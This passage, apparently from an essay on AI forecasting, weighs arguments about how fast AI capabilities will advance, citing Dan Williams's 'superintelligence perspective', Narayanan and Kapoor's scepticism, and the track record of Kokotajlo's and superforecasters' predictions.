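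Smith's other point is more troubling for people who find gradual progress reassuring. The leap in mathematics that changed Patel's mind took only about three years, and nobody counts it as an explosion. If that pace continues, he expects AI to surpass people in most fields within a fairly small number of years. Steady progress can also have sudden effects, because a technology often does little for an industry until it is good enough to be worth buying, and then changes that industry quickly.

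Smith is probably too dismissive of a few extra years. Suppose people need six months to notice a new kind of failure, find the cause and fix it. If AI takes six months to go from its present level to far beyond human ability, they can do this once. If it takes five years, they can do it ten times, and if it takes ten years, 20 times. The pauses after the 2026 incidents were useful only because there was still time to use what the companies had learned.

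In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) separates the direction of AI progress from its speed and scale, which arguments about speed tend to mix up. He describes a "superintelligence perspective" that makes three predictions: AI will soon automate most AI research, this will quickly produce systems far better than any human expert, and those systems will transform the world almost at once. Each prediction combines a claim about direction with one about speed and scale. Williams is sceptical about the speed and scale, but he thinks the best sceptical arguments don't challenge the direction and that none of them is conclusive even about speed.

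This fits much of the evidence on bottlenecks and adoption, which concerns how long things take. It fits the strongest versions of "too narrow" less well, because someone who believes that no computer can ever have general intelligence also disputes the direction. Williams would probably not call that responsible scepticism, though. Narayanan and Kapoor are harder to place. They expect capabilities to keep rising and people to keep control, and whether people keep control is a question of direction as well as speed.

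Williams points out that people with the superintelligence perspective have forecast AI's abilities well. Superforecasters in a 2022 tournament gave AI only a 2.3% chance of the Mathematical Olympiad gold medal that it won in 2025. Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for AI up to 2026 has also held up surprisingly well. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that his technical predictions were remarkably accurate, but say that he mostly got the direction of AI's effects on society wrong, which he conceded in a discussion with one of them. His record is therefore a good reason to take his forecasts of AI's capabilities seriously, but a much weaker reason to trust anyone's predictions about what people and institutions will do with AI.
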